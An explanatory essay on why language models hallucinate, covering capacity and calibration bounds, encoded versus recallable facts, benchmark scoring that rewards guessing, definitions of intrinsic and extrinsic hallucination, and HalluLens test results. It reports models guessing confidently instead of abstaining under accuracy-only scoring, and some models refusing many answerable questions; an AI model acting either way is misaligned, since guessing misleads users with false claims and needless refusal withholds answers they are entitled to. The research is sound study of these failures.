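A confidence threshold can't remove these errors, because a threshold above x* excludes every fact, and one low enough to include the facts also includes the 45 wrong dates.

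Giving up some recall does help if the store is designed to do so from the start. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the false-positive rate for any level of recall. With 3 bits per fact, a store that accepts every fact must also accept at least one non-fact in eight. If it accepts only half of the facts, the bound drops to one in 256, which is one or two of the 364 wrong dates. A model could therefore make up far fewer things, but it would have to abstain on half of what it had read. The paper also shows that general rules compete with single facts for the same memory. When small transformers of a fixed size were trained on more rules, more false claims scored as high as facts.

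Guo and Li assume that every fact appeared in the training data. The errors they describe are therefore in addition to those that Kalai and colleagues derive from facts that appear only once.

Guo and Li trained tiny transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The trained models came within about 12% of the theoretical optimum, but they gave some strings outside the set the same high scores as strings in it. Guo and Li then fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random number codes or real book numbers (ISBNs), and these runs were 14–22% from the optimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably change the trade-off between memory and errors. In both experiments, the models judged claims, whereas a chatbot has to produce an answer, so the results support the explanation of chatbot errors only indirectly.

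### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Storage no longer seems to limit the largest models' knowledge of facts from Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a fact is in the weights from whether the model can produce it when asked, which an accuracy score combines. The paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

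In the test for whether a model has encoded a fact, the model receives the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model either continues the sentence or answers a question about it, without reasoning first. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the graded responses to either task are correct.

They use a stricter test for whether a model knows a fact. The model must correctly answer four questions without the Wikipedia text, two in each direction. For example, it must say where Oasis played its first gig, and also which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

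Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than four million responses. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), they failed to recall 25–33% of them (the paper's results section gives 26–34%). With thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. In models designed to reason this way, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded. The questions don't require several steps of inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall information it already has.

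The gap between what a model has encoded and what it can directly recall is larger for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Recall also fell when a question reversed the order of the original text. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question kept that order and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder.

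Smaller models still cannot store as many facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not answer questions about fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, which fits the capacity results. The findings for frontier models, however, cover only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training data. They therefore give little reason to expect the 95% figure to hold for obscure facts, such as the birthdays of village schoolteachers.

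Information can therefore survive into the weights and still not reach the answer. The same weights can produce the right name when a question is asked in one direction and a wrong name when it is reversed. A scanner's recording, by contrast, stays the same however a radiologist later asks about it. Calderon and colleagues also needed the original text and the correct answer to find out what the weights contained, which someone with a real question doesn't have.

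### Could anyone compute a residual?

The objection is partly right. Answers about Einstein depend on facts about Einstein, so we shouldn't treat every closed-book answer as a guess from population statistics. But a residual also requires recorded data and a known operator.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, suggest treating language as a sensor for the world, but they describe the mapping from world to text as generally unknown and lossy. They argue that many different states of the world can lead to similar texts, and that more data alone may not resolve the ambiguity. Texts about a birthday come from registrars, biographers and people who copied from one another. Nobody can calculate what the web would contain if a particular person had a different birthday, whereas a physicist can calculate what a scanner would record from a different brain.

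The developers know how training turns texts into weights, so in principle they could use this to test an answer. They could replace 14 March with 9 October in every training text about Einstein's birthday, repeat the entire training run with the same random choices, and compare the new weights with the real ones. The difference would be a residual, and it would be evidence against 9 October. But this test requires the training texts, and anyone who has them can look up the date. The comparison would also show only which date agrees with the texts. If every text about a person contained the same mistake, the mistaken date would have a residual of zero.

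People who test models can sometimes check answers against the training texts, as the HalluLens benchmark does. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually can't, because the texts are not in the model's input. Asking the model again only produces another answer from the same weights.

Imagine a hospital that has compressed the scans of millions of patients into one small file and deleted the raw recordings. On request, a program draws a patient's brain from the file. The drawings contain real information about many patients, so a doctor has reason to consult them. But if a drawing shows a lesion, the doctor can't compute what the scanner would have recorded from such a brain and compare that with the actual recording, which is gone. The lesion may come from the patient's scan, or the program may have filled a gap with something typical.

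*Do You Remember?* (Yu, Zheng and Yu, 2026) describes hallucination as an inherent property of lossy decompression. Its experiments are on images of faces, so applying this description to factual answers is an analogy without direct evidence. The analogy is also imperfect, because blur or blockiness in a heavily compressed photograph warns the viewer that detail is missing, but a wrong year in an answer carries no such warning.

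People can still trust a memory because of its track record, as they trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. If a model has given the right birthday for 95 of 100 famous physicists, that is a good reason to believe its answer about the next famous physicist, but a much weaker reason to believe its answer about Tessaro. The person asking may not know which case is closer to theirs.

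## How much error is unavoidable without evidence about the case?

When a model gives someone's birthday from memory, the reader can't tell whether the training texts contained it. But statisticians can estimate how often a model will be asked about facts missing from its training texts. Several researchers have used these estimates to derive lower limits on a model's error rate.

The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates how likely the next item in a sample is to be something new. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, with eight mentions for each of 100 famous people and one for each of 200 other people. We can remove one mention at random and treat it as the next one. The other 999 mentions will still include that person's birthday unless the person is one of the 200 mentioned only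 once. The probability that the next mention in the same kind of text is about somebody new is therefore about 200/1,000, or 20%. This is the share of mentions that are about people who appear only once, not the share of people who do, which is two-thirds here.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies the estimate to arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from patterns in the data. Examples include a person's birthday and what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. Sums are not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules of addition.

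### Why would a good predictor make up dates?

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to programs that generate text. If a model is calibrated, all the statements to which it gives a particular probability have that probability, on average, in real text.

Suppose a calibrated model has learned from the 1,000 mentions and writes new ones. In real text, about 20% of mentions are about people missing from the training set. To match this, the model has to give at least roughly 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen, and the training data doesn't show which of those are true. If the model spreads the 20% evenly over the 365 possible dates for each new person, 364/365 of that probability goes to false dates. The model then gives a false birthday in 19.95% of its statements.

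Kalai and Vempala prove a general version:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − corrections

Miscalibration is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as the ratio of possible falsehoods to facts rises. For birthdays, one correction in the simplest version of the bound is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, or 300/364, which is 0.82. Subtracting that from 20% puts the bound below zero. The bound is more useful for lunches because there are far more ways to be wrong about who ate what, where and why. If half of all posts about lunches appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

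Kalai and colleagues later proved a sharper bound that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". For birthdays it is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer), N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. In their example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. With 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or 18%. They also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so nobody could raise the limit by much.

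These results assume nearly ideal conditions. Every training statement is true, and the examples are independent draws from a world that doesn't change. The errors would occur even without the memory limits discussed earlier. The most important assumption is that nothing the model has seen favours one unseen answer over another. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest result, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Someone who has to name Maria Tessaro's birthday without any evidence about it is in the same position.

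Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make things up when it is given a text to summarise or translate. Anyone who can detect such errors by comparing the output with the source can also filter them out.

The bound doesn't explain every invented fact. Authors want people to find their work, so an article's title usually appears in several places, and the singleton rate for titles should be low. Yet models have been notorious for citing articles that don't exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

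Many facts can appear only once even in a collection as large as the web. Developers remove duplicates from training data, and many posts and minutes of public meetings contain details that nobody repeats. In many collections that follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship using bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records were repeated, they varied the share that appeared exactly once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose,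 so the false share could stay well below 100% even when every record appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5% of it. The models became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced fewer new statements, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups that used fine-tuned language models. The strength of each effect varied considerably with the model and the data, so the experiments support the direction of the relationship better than its exact size.

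### Why is generating harder than judging?

Kalai and colleagues also connect a model's errors to a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in their imagined test are valid ones drawn from real text, and half are falsehoods drawn at random. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

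generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. Here δ is the difference between two probabilities: the total that the model gives to the statements it accepts, and the total that real text gives to those same statements.

Suppose a village has 1,000 people whose birthdays real text mentions equally often, and the training data cover only 500 of them. There are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. A calibrated model gives each known birthday its correct probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining half of its probability over the 182,500 possible statements about the other 500 people, so each gets 1/365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model rejects all of these statements, including the 500 that are true. Those 500 make up a quarter of the test, so the classification error rate is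 0.25. The model accepts the 500 known birthdays, which have a total probability of one half both in the model and in real text, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.25 − 0.003 = 0.497, and the model's actual error rate is ½ × 364/365, or 0.499.

The factor of 2 arises because true statements make up only half of the test. The 500 rejected truths are therefore a quarter of the test but half of real text. A calibrated model has to give the rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, which is half. Nearly all of the rejected statements are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

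The model could avoid every error by writing only about the 500 people it knows. It would then give the accepted statements a probability of 1, where real text gives them one half. δ would therefore be 0.5, and the bound would fall below zero, which would be consistent with making no errors. But pretraining discourages this solution because the standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to real text. A single mention of another villager in that text would make the loss infinite.

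Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason to expect a small δ. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to this factor, measured at a factor of 1, has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling of this kind would lower the loss, so training can still improve the model. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

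Not all errors come from missing information. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer. The same method would not help a model find Maria Tessaro's birthday, because her name doesn't contain the date.

### Why do chatbots guess when they could abstain?

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to make it state fewer falsehoods, and this can make it less calibrated. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less so afterwards. The pretraining bound therefore doesn't make errors unavoidable in a finished chatbot. Yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even when prompted to answer only if it knew.

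Kalai and colleagues attribute wrong answers partly to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

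They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score for an answer is positive only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points. A blind guess at a birthday loses almost 3 points on average.

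The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks slightly higher. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, o4-mini scores −201 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −56. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, better than either model, although neither was told about the penalty.

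The later *Nature* version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when the question states the scoring rule. It used SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four frontier models tested scored below zero without the safeguard, which means they guessed too often even when the question stated the penalty.

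It is easy to prove that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but harder to show that this is why chatbots guess. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can make a useful safeguard look bad. It does not show how often developers have rejected a safeguard for this reason, or how much less their models would make up if they hadn't.

### Could enough training data remove the errors?

A separate line of theory uses the limits of computation instead of statistics. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved in 2024 that, for some ways of defining the correct answers, every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions. One can see why by numbering all possible programs and all possible questions, then defining the correct answer to question i so that it differs from the answers of the first i programs. Program 7 then gets question 7 and every later question wrong, and every other program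 likewise fails from its own number onwards.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result but deny that it explains the errors people see. An infinite set of questions can still have a tiny probability of being asked. If someone draws the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of drawing one of them is about one in a million.

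With enough correct training data, the probability of a wrong answer can provably be made as small as one likes. The proof uses a program that stores training questions up to a certain length with their answers. If the program receives a stored question, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns nothing. Once the training set is big enough, it contains almost every question that anyone is likely to ask.

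The amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and "When was Maria Tessaro born?" is longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is huge, though they don't suggest that real models need so much data. They show that no method can do much better without assumptions about how language works. They argue that when a model makes frequent errors, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, not the theorem about infinitely many questions.

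This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's result, which applies to a training set of a given size that leaves some facts out. Suzuki and colleagues let the training set grow until the probability of meeting an unseen question is close to zero, which brings Kalai and Vempala's lower limit close to zero too. (Kalai and Vempala draw the training documents from the true distribution, and the gap arises because the sample is finite. Suzuki and colleagues wrongly describe the earlier result as being about training data whose distribution differs from the real world's.) Kalai and Vempala also assume that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, an assumption Suzuki and colleagues don't need because almost nothing that people ask about remains unseen. In Tessaro's case, having enough data means that somebody has recorded her birthday and put it in the training set.

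Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough for a model with incomplete data to avoid errors if it still makes new statements. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose there are a million unseen statements, at most 1,000 of them are true, and each is equally likely to be true. Any unseen statement that the model might produce then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so with a probability of at least 99.9% the model can produce a falsehood.

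They also prove a limit on how often this happens. Let u be the share of the model's output that is new, K the largest possible number of facts, and U the number of unseen statements. With probability at least 1 − c,

error rate ≥ u · (1 − K/(c · U))

for any c between K/U and 1. With the same numbers and c = 0.05, the bracket equals 0.98. If 10% of the model's statements are new, then at least 9.8% of all its statements are false, with a probability of at least 95%.

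The size of the training set doesn't appear in this formula. In Kalai and Vempala's comparable bound, one correction grows with the number of training documents and eventually cancels the bound, which left open whether a large enough training set would remove the errors. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps innovating at the same rate. The program in Suzuki and colleagues' proof avoids this limit because it only repeats stored answers or returns nothing.

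The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned addition will probably get a sum right even if that sum wasn't in its training data. The theorem doesn't apply in such cases because the training data favour some unseen statements over others. It fits much better for the birthdays of people who don't appear in the training data.

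The experiments in *Innovation* offer only limited support for the theory. In one experiment, simple word-sequence models learned from made-up biographies, and every new biography they produced was false. Das and Srivastava note that one might have expected this because the biographies had so little structure. In another, the models learned from 2,350 customer reviews, and the rate of new output closely tracked the rate of output that judges rejected. But the judges, a human and four language models, decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true.

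### What can someone do with an error rate?

None of these bounds applies to a model that abstains whenever it lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In the village, a model that gave the 500 birthdays it had learned and abstained on the rest would make no errors, but it would have to distinguish the birthdays it had learned from those it had not. Recognising missing information is sometimes easy. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that has learned no Māori can simply reply "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how reliable each answer is.

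If the village model always answers, asking it for each of the 1,000 people's birthdays would produce about 501 correct dates (the 500 it learned and one or two lucky guesses) and about 499 wrong ones. The bound guarantees at least 497 wrong dates but doesn't identify them, whereas a patient's residual is specific to that patient's image. The worst-case kernel size also limits how far a consistent reconstruction can be from the truth, but under a bound on the error rate, a wrong birthday could be off by a day or by six months.

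The bounds assume that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data, so the error rate for a particular user may differ. It will be lower than average for someone who asks mainly about famous physicists and higher for someone researching the families of one village. To estimate their own rate, users would need to count how often each fact appears in the training texts, which few developers publish.

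## Do the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination mark this difference?

People use "hallucination" for both an invented birthday and a misquoted document, although a reader with the document can catch the misquotation. Language researchers have two narrower terms that seem to separate these cases. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text in the model's input, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts.

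The terms work reasonably well when there is a source. A closed-book question has no source, so nearly every claim in the answer is extrinsic, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers have since redefined both terms in conflicting ways, and imaging researchers use them to mean something else.

### Summaries of news articles

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, introduced the distinction for computer-written summaries of articles. They counted any part of a summary as a hallucination if the article didn't support it and a reader couldn't infer it from the article. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused names or ideas from the article, and extrinsic if it brought in something from elsewhere.

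One article reported that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A model's summary called his rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentioned both Khan and the office but didn't confirm that he had held it. Another model renamed the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is extrinsic because the name Nigel wasn't in the article. A third model added that the election was in 2016, which is correct but also extrinsic because the article didn't give the year.

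Maynez and colleagues collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four models, along with the introductory sentence the journalist had written for each article. Three annotators compared each sentence with its article, and a hallucination counted only if all three marked it. Depending on the model, 73–79% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63–72% of summaries and intrinsic ones in 17–20%, with some summaries containing both. The journalists' sentences had extrinsic content even more often (73.1%), because journalists tend to add background that the rest of the article leaves out.

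The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed, so the false share may include some disputed cases. The extrinsic category therefore contained a lot of invented material from models and a lot of background from journalists, which the researchers presumed to be true and didn't check.

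Faithfulness (agreement with a given text) is also easier to test automatically than factuality (agreement with the world). Maynez and colleagues trained a program to judge whether an article supports a summary. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with annotators' judgments of faithfulness but only 0.26 with their judgments of factuality. They also warn that a model could get a perfect score from such a program by copying the article's first sentence. That summary would be faithful even if the sentence were false.

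They didn't intend these terms for text without a source. In their view, open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text". Closed-book answering is open-ended in that the input doesn't contain the answer, but the person asking still wants a true one.

### What is the source when there is no document?

Many later papers build on the wording of the terms in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), where intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output can't be verified from it. If an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. If a summary of an article about COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has started clinical trials, which the article doesn't mention, the addition is extrinsic. Ji and colleagues point out that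 such additions can be true.

This wording changes the category of some cases. Maynez and colleagues classed "former London mayor" as intrinsic because the words came from the article. Under the later wording, it is extrinsic unless the article contradicts it.

The survey also counts accurate recall as hallucination when the recalled fact isn't in the source text. Ji and colleagues apply the term to a model that recites a real phone number from its training data. By the same reasoning, a model that gives Albert Einstein's correct birthday from memory would be hallucinating.

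This definition labels nearly every closed-book answer extrinsic. The question "When did the Forth Bridge open?" neither supports nor contradicts the correct answer, 1890, or a wrong one, such as 1889. But if someone asks how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the prompt contradicts any answer other than one, so a wrong count is intrinsic.

For question answering, however, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition. They say that researchers in this area mainly treat world knowledge as the source and so focus on intrinsic hallucination. The survey's examples compare answers with Wikipedia pages. One answer called the Dow Jones Industrial Average an index of 30 stock indexes, but Wikipedia describes it as an index of 30 companies, so the survey classes the error as intrinsic. The same answer, "1889", is therefore extrinsic if the source is the question and intrinsic if the source is world knowledge.

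Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, restate the two terms but define extrinsic output as something that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify. With this addition, "1890" is no longer extrinsic, since any encyclopaedia confirms it. They then argue that the old categories don't suit general-purpose chatbots, whose errors are mostly factual, and replace them with another pair:

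- A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes a claim that nobody can verify. One of their examples is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence.
- A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. An answer that goes from 2x = 8 to x = 3 belongs here.

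This pair fits closed-book answers better, because a correct answer no longer counts as a hallucination. But to apply the factuality category, someone has to look up the facts, which the person asking hasn't done.

### The same words in imaging

The word hallucination came from computer vision, where, according to Ji and colleagues, researchers first used it in a mostly positive sense, such as for the detail that software adds when it sharpens a low-resolution picture. Imaging researchers later adopted the terms intrinsic and extrinsic.

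In their paper on DynamicDPS, a method for improving MRI scans, Kim and colleagues define the two terms as follows:

intrinsic: A x̂ ≠ A x_true

extrinsic: (I − A⁺A) x̂ ≠ (I − A⁺A) x_true

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and x_true is the real object. A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which turns data back into the part of an image that the data determine, and I is the identity, which leaves an image unchanged. I − A⁺A therefore keeps only the null-space part, which the data don't determine. An intrinsic hallucination is an error that would have changed the data, and an extrinsic one is an error in the null-space part.

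For the detector that records the sum of two pixels, A⁺A replaces both pixels with their average. Suppose the true object is (7, 3). The reconstruction (9, 1) has the correct sum, so its error is purely extrinsic. The reconstruction (7, 4) meets both definitions, because its sum is wrong and its null-space part is (1.5, −1.5) instead of (2, −2).

In *HalluGen*, Kim and colleagues made the categories exclusive. An extrinsic hallucination now also has to agree with the measurement, so (7, 4) is only intrinsic. They write the new definition as

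A(x̂) = A(x_true), but A⁻¹(A(x̂)) ≠ A⁻¹(A(x_true))

No image can satisfy this literally, because if A(x̂) and A(x_true) are equal, applying A⁻¹ to both must give equal results. The intended meaning is clear from how the images were selected. An extrinsic example was accepted only if it differed little from the truth in the simulated measurement but substantially in the image itself. In effect, the second condition is x̂ ≠ x_true.

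The false structures they planted in brain scans followed this pattern. The intrinsic set contradicted the measurement, but it was also further from the true image (mean squared error 0.058) than the extrinsic set (0.041).

Kim and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect hallucinations from the reconstruction and the measurement, without the true image. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated image above a random clean one, where guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.91 on intrinsic errors and 0.77 on extrinsic ones. The measurement alone can't reveal an extrinsic error, so the detector must have learned something about what real brains look like, or about traces that the planting method leaves. On real outputs from other restoration systems, it scored 0.73. Human labels for such images are also uncertain, since two experts who marked hallucinated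 patches in 50 images had an agreement of only 0.30, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### How far do the two uses match?

In both summarization and imaging, a person with the source or the recording can check for intrinsic errors, while extrinsic content goes beyond what they have. But the two fields classify correct additions differently. In a summary, the unsupported year 2016 is an extrinsic hallucination even though it is right. In imaging, an extrinsic error is false by definition, so the extrinsic formula doesn't apply if a prior correctly fills in the null-space part of (7, 3) and the reconstruction equals the truth.

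Because of this difference, a reader can call a sentence extrinsic by comparing it with the article, without knowing whether it is true, whereas calling part of an image extrinsic in the imaging sense requires the true image. Bhadra and colleagues needed the true image to draw their null-space map for the same reason.

The DynamicDPS paper cites Bhadra and colleagues for its categories, along with VideoHallucer, a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos. According to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), VideoHallucer has separate categories for "extrinsic factual" and "extrinsic non-factual" hallucinations. The imaging formulas don't allow for extrinsic hallucinations that are factual.

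Intrinsic errors differ too. If the simulated data from a reconstruction differ from the data that the true object would have produced, the reconstruction must be wrong. A text source, however, can itself be wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a supplied text that says Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 is correct but contradicts the text, so its answer is an intrinsic hallucination.

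A closed-book question is equivalent to an instrument that always returns zero (A = 0), so under the imaging formulas no answer can be intrinsic. A⁺A is also zero, and the extrinsic formula becomes

x̂ ≠ x_true

An extrinsic hallucination is then just a wrong answer. Unlike the original text definition, the formula distinguishes 1889 from 1890, but using it requires already knowing when the bridge opened.

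### Training data as the reference

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes the model's training data as a reference, which exists even when the input contains no source. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input. This includes unsupported additions as well as contradictions, so the year 2016 in the summary about Goldsmith could be intrinsic under this definition.

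Bang and colleagues treat factuality as separate from hallucination. Suppose someone asks in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 describes the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is out of date, since Paris held the Games in 2024, but it matches the training data, so they call it a factuality error and not a hallucination. If the model says Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the answer is an extrinsic hallucination. Now suppose the model receives a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model says Paris, the answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

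Four closed-book answers show how the definitions differ. Suppose Maria Tessaro, the invented schoolteacher, was born on 9 October, and a parish register records this but no training text does. The "text source" column uses Ji and colleagues' wording, treating the question as the source, and the "factuality" column uses Huang and colleagues' categories.

| Answer | Text source | Factuality | Imaging, with A = 0 | Training data |
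|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 (true, in the training texts) | Extrinsic | None | None | None |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo (outdated, in the training texts) | Extrinsic | Factuality hallucination | Extrinsic | None |
| Tessaro was born on 14 March (false, not in the training texts) | Extrinsic | Factuality hallucination | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Tessaro was born on 9 October (a lucky guess) | Extrinsic | None | None | Extrinsic |

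The factuality and imaging columns flag the same answers because both compare the answer with the truth. If nobody could find the register, Huang and colleagues would class both birthdays as fabrications, because they include unverifiable claims in that category. The training-data column flags both birthdays whether or not the register can be found, because the model had no basis for either.

Later researchers don't always notice the change of meaning. Hajji and colleagues use the training-data definition but credit it to Ji and colleagues, whose survey defines extrinsic hallucination by the source text. Hajji and colleagues also argue that, under the split between faithfulness and factuality, the answer 1998 in the Google example would count as faithful because it is correct. But Huang and colleagues' faithfulness category covers answers that contradict the supplied text.

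### What do the HalluLens tests measure?

Bang and colleagues built three tests of extrinsic hallucination and ran them on 13 models from 2024. They generate new test questions for each evaluation to keep the questions from leaking into training data.

PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, based on Wikipedia pages that range from obscure to prominent. Another language model grades the answers, and the test counts refusals, such as "I don't know", separately. Since the answers should all be in the training data, an ideal model would never refuse.

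LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. Software splits each answer into individual claims and looks for support in Wikipedia. The researchers chose not to use web search, because current web pages might contain facts newer than the training data.

The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that don't exist. For some questions, the researchers mixed parts of real names to invent species or medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". For others, they used language models to invent businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The researchers checked the names against databases or a search engine to make sure they weren't real. A model fails if it answers as though the thing were real.

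These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Short questions refused | Wrong when it answered | Long-answer claims supported | Invented things accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 71.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 56.9 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 75.5 | 38.1 | 83.5 |

Per 100 short questions, GPT-4o gave about 53 correct answers and 43 wrong ones. Llama 3.1 405B gave about 32 correct answers and only 12 wrong ones because it refused so often. A general tendency to refuse may also explain part of its good result on invented things. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of the invented things, but it refused 83% of the questions that had answers. But this tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Sonnet refused as many short questions as Llama 3.1 405B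 and still accepted more than five times as many invented things.

GPT-4o's acceptance rate also varied with the type of name. It accepted 66% of the mixed-up species and medicines but 19% of the invented businesses, events and products.

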